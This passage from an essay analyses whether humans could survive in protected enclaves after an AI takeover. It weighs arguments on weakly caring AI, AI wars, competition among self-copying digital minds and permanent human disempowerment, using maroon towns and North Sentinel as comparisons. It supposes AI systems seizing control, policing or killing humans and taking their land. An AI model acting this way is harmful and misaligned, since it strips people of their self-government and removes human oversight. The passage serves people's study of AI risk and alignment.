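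Greenblatt replied that by slight care he meant a willingness to give up that share. This answers the objection, but it makes it true almost by definition that slight care leads to human survival. It is then uncertain whether an AI would care in that way, and a mild preference for human survival would no longer be enough.

Even an AI willing to make sacrifices to spare people might not do so if it were impatient, since a month's delay could then seem a large loss. It might also never get around to such a small priority, as people often don't. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, adds that humans would probably fight back rather than wait passively while industry destroyed their surroundings, and so expects a takeover to end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction. Resistance would turn a harmless population into a threat, and an AI with only a weak wish to spare people might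 then stop sparing them.

### Care for something other than autonomy

An AI that cared about humans could act on that concern in ways that ended their self-government. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared only very slightly might keep people in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Scanning their brains and keeping them as software would use even less, perhaps around a trillionth of its resources. The fewer resources an AI was willing to devote to humans, the more likely it would be to choose one of these options over leaving people their land.

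An AI might also have strong views about how people should live. One that cared about health could forbid dangerous work, and one that cared about equality could divide an enclave's common land, much as the Jamaican Assembly tried to do in 1842. Missionaries who approach uncontacted peoples show that strong concern for the wrong thing can be more dangerous than indifference. An enclave would need the AI to care about its people's choices, including choices the AI considered foolish.

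Security could be another reason for control. Soares argued that an AI might kill humans to stop them from building a rival. Shulman replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person, so it would not need to kill anyone. That would save lives, but a community policed this way would have much less privacy than the maroon towns had under their superintendents.

### Competition among AI systems

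Christiano considers war between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Delaying growth by a few days to spare people hardly matters to an economy that will last for billions of years, but the same delay could decide a war. An AI that would be willing to spare people in peacetime might therefore take their land to avoid losing to a rival.

Competition could also gradually displace the AI systems that care about humans. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* starts with fairly kind AI systems and a protected zone around Earth. Digital minds can copy and alter themselves, so if even a few start grabbing whatever resources they can, their descendants hold a growing share until the kinder systems are too weak to protect anyone. This could take only decades because the minds would think and reproduce so quickly.

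How fast this happened would depend on how much kindness slowed growth. Suppose one group of AI systems doubles in size every year, while another spares human land and grows by 90 per cent. After 20 years the kinder group would be about 36 per cent the size of its rival, because $(1.9/2)^{20}\approx0.36$. If kindness slowed growth by a billionth, the difference would be too small to notice. Competition is therefore most dangerous early on, while the systems are still fighting over Earth. If they could agree to protect human land during that period, they might be able to keep the agreement for a very long time with little loss of growth.

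### Living at someone else's discretion

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people could live very well under powerful AI without ever regaining control of their future. Farm animals suffer largely because people use them, and planters mistreated enslaved people for the same reason. An advanced AI would have no use for humans, so it would not have that motive to harm them. It could give them excellent lives using a small share of resources.

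This is an advantage over the maroons' position, but it would not make people secure. One commenter pointed out that the arrangement needs humans to matter enough for the AI to keep them, but not enough for it to share power. If they came to matter slightly less, they could go extinct.

Even legal ownership might not make people independent. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked how a society could respect the property rights of dogs, since a dog cannot tell when someone is cheating it. The reader suggested that AI systems might let people lose everything in bad bargains and then give them an income. The income would keep them fed, but an enclave that had signed away its land would depend on an allowance that somebody else could change.

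North Sentinel is a more hopeful model because India supplies the islanders with nothing. They would be in great danger if India stopped leaving them alone, but for now they make their own rules and depend on nobody for food. An enclave that fed itself would likewise need only to be left alone, which would require less of an AI than permanent support.

### Restraint and alignment

This protection depends heavily on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. Partial alignment might be enough, since an AI could fail to share most human goals and still leave an enclave's land alone. But alignment with an owner's wishes would not be enough to protect the enclave, because a perfectly obedient AI would take the land if its owner asked for it.

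People would also have to do most of this work before any enclave needed it, while they could still train AI systems and write laws for them. After a defeat, maroons could improve their defences by moving the village or finding a better place for an ambush. If an AI stopped caring about an enclave, the people living there would have no similar way to fix the problem, and they might not learn of the change until machines arrived to clear their fields.

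A community can still do something to protect itself. Uncontacted peoples leave crossed spears on paths to warn strangers away, and the Sentinelese shoot at people who land. These defences are fairly effective against fishermen and missionaries. They would not stop the Indian navy, so the islanders' safety depends on India continuing to keep its navy away.
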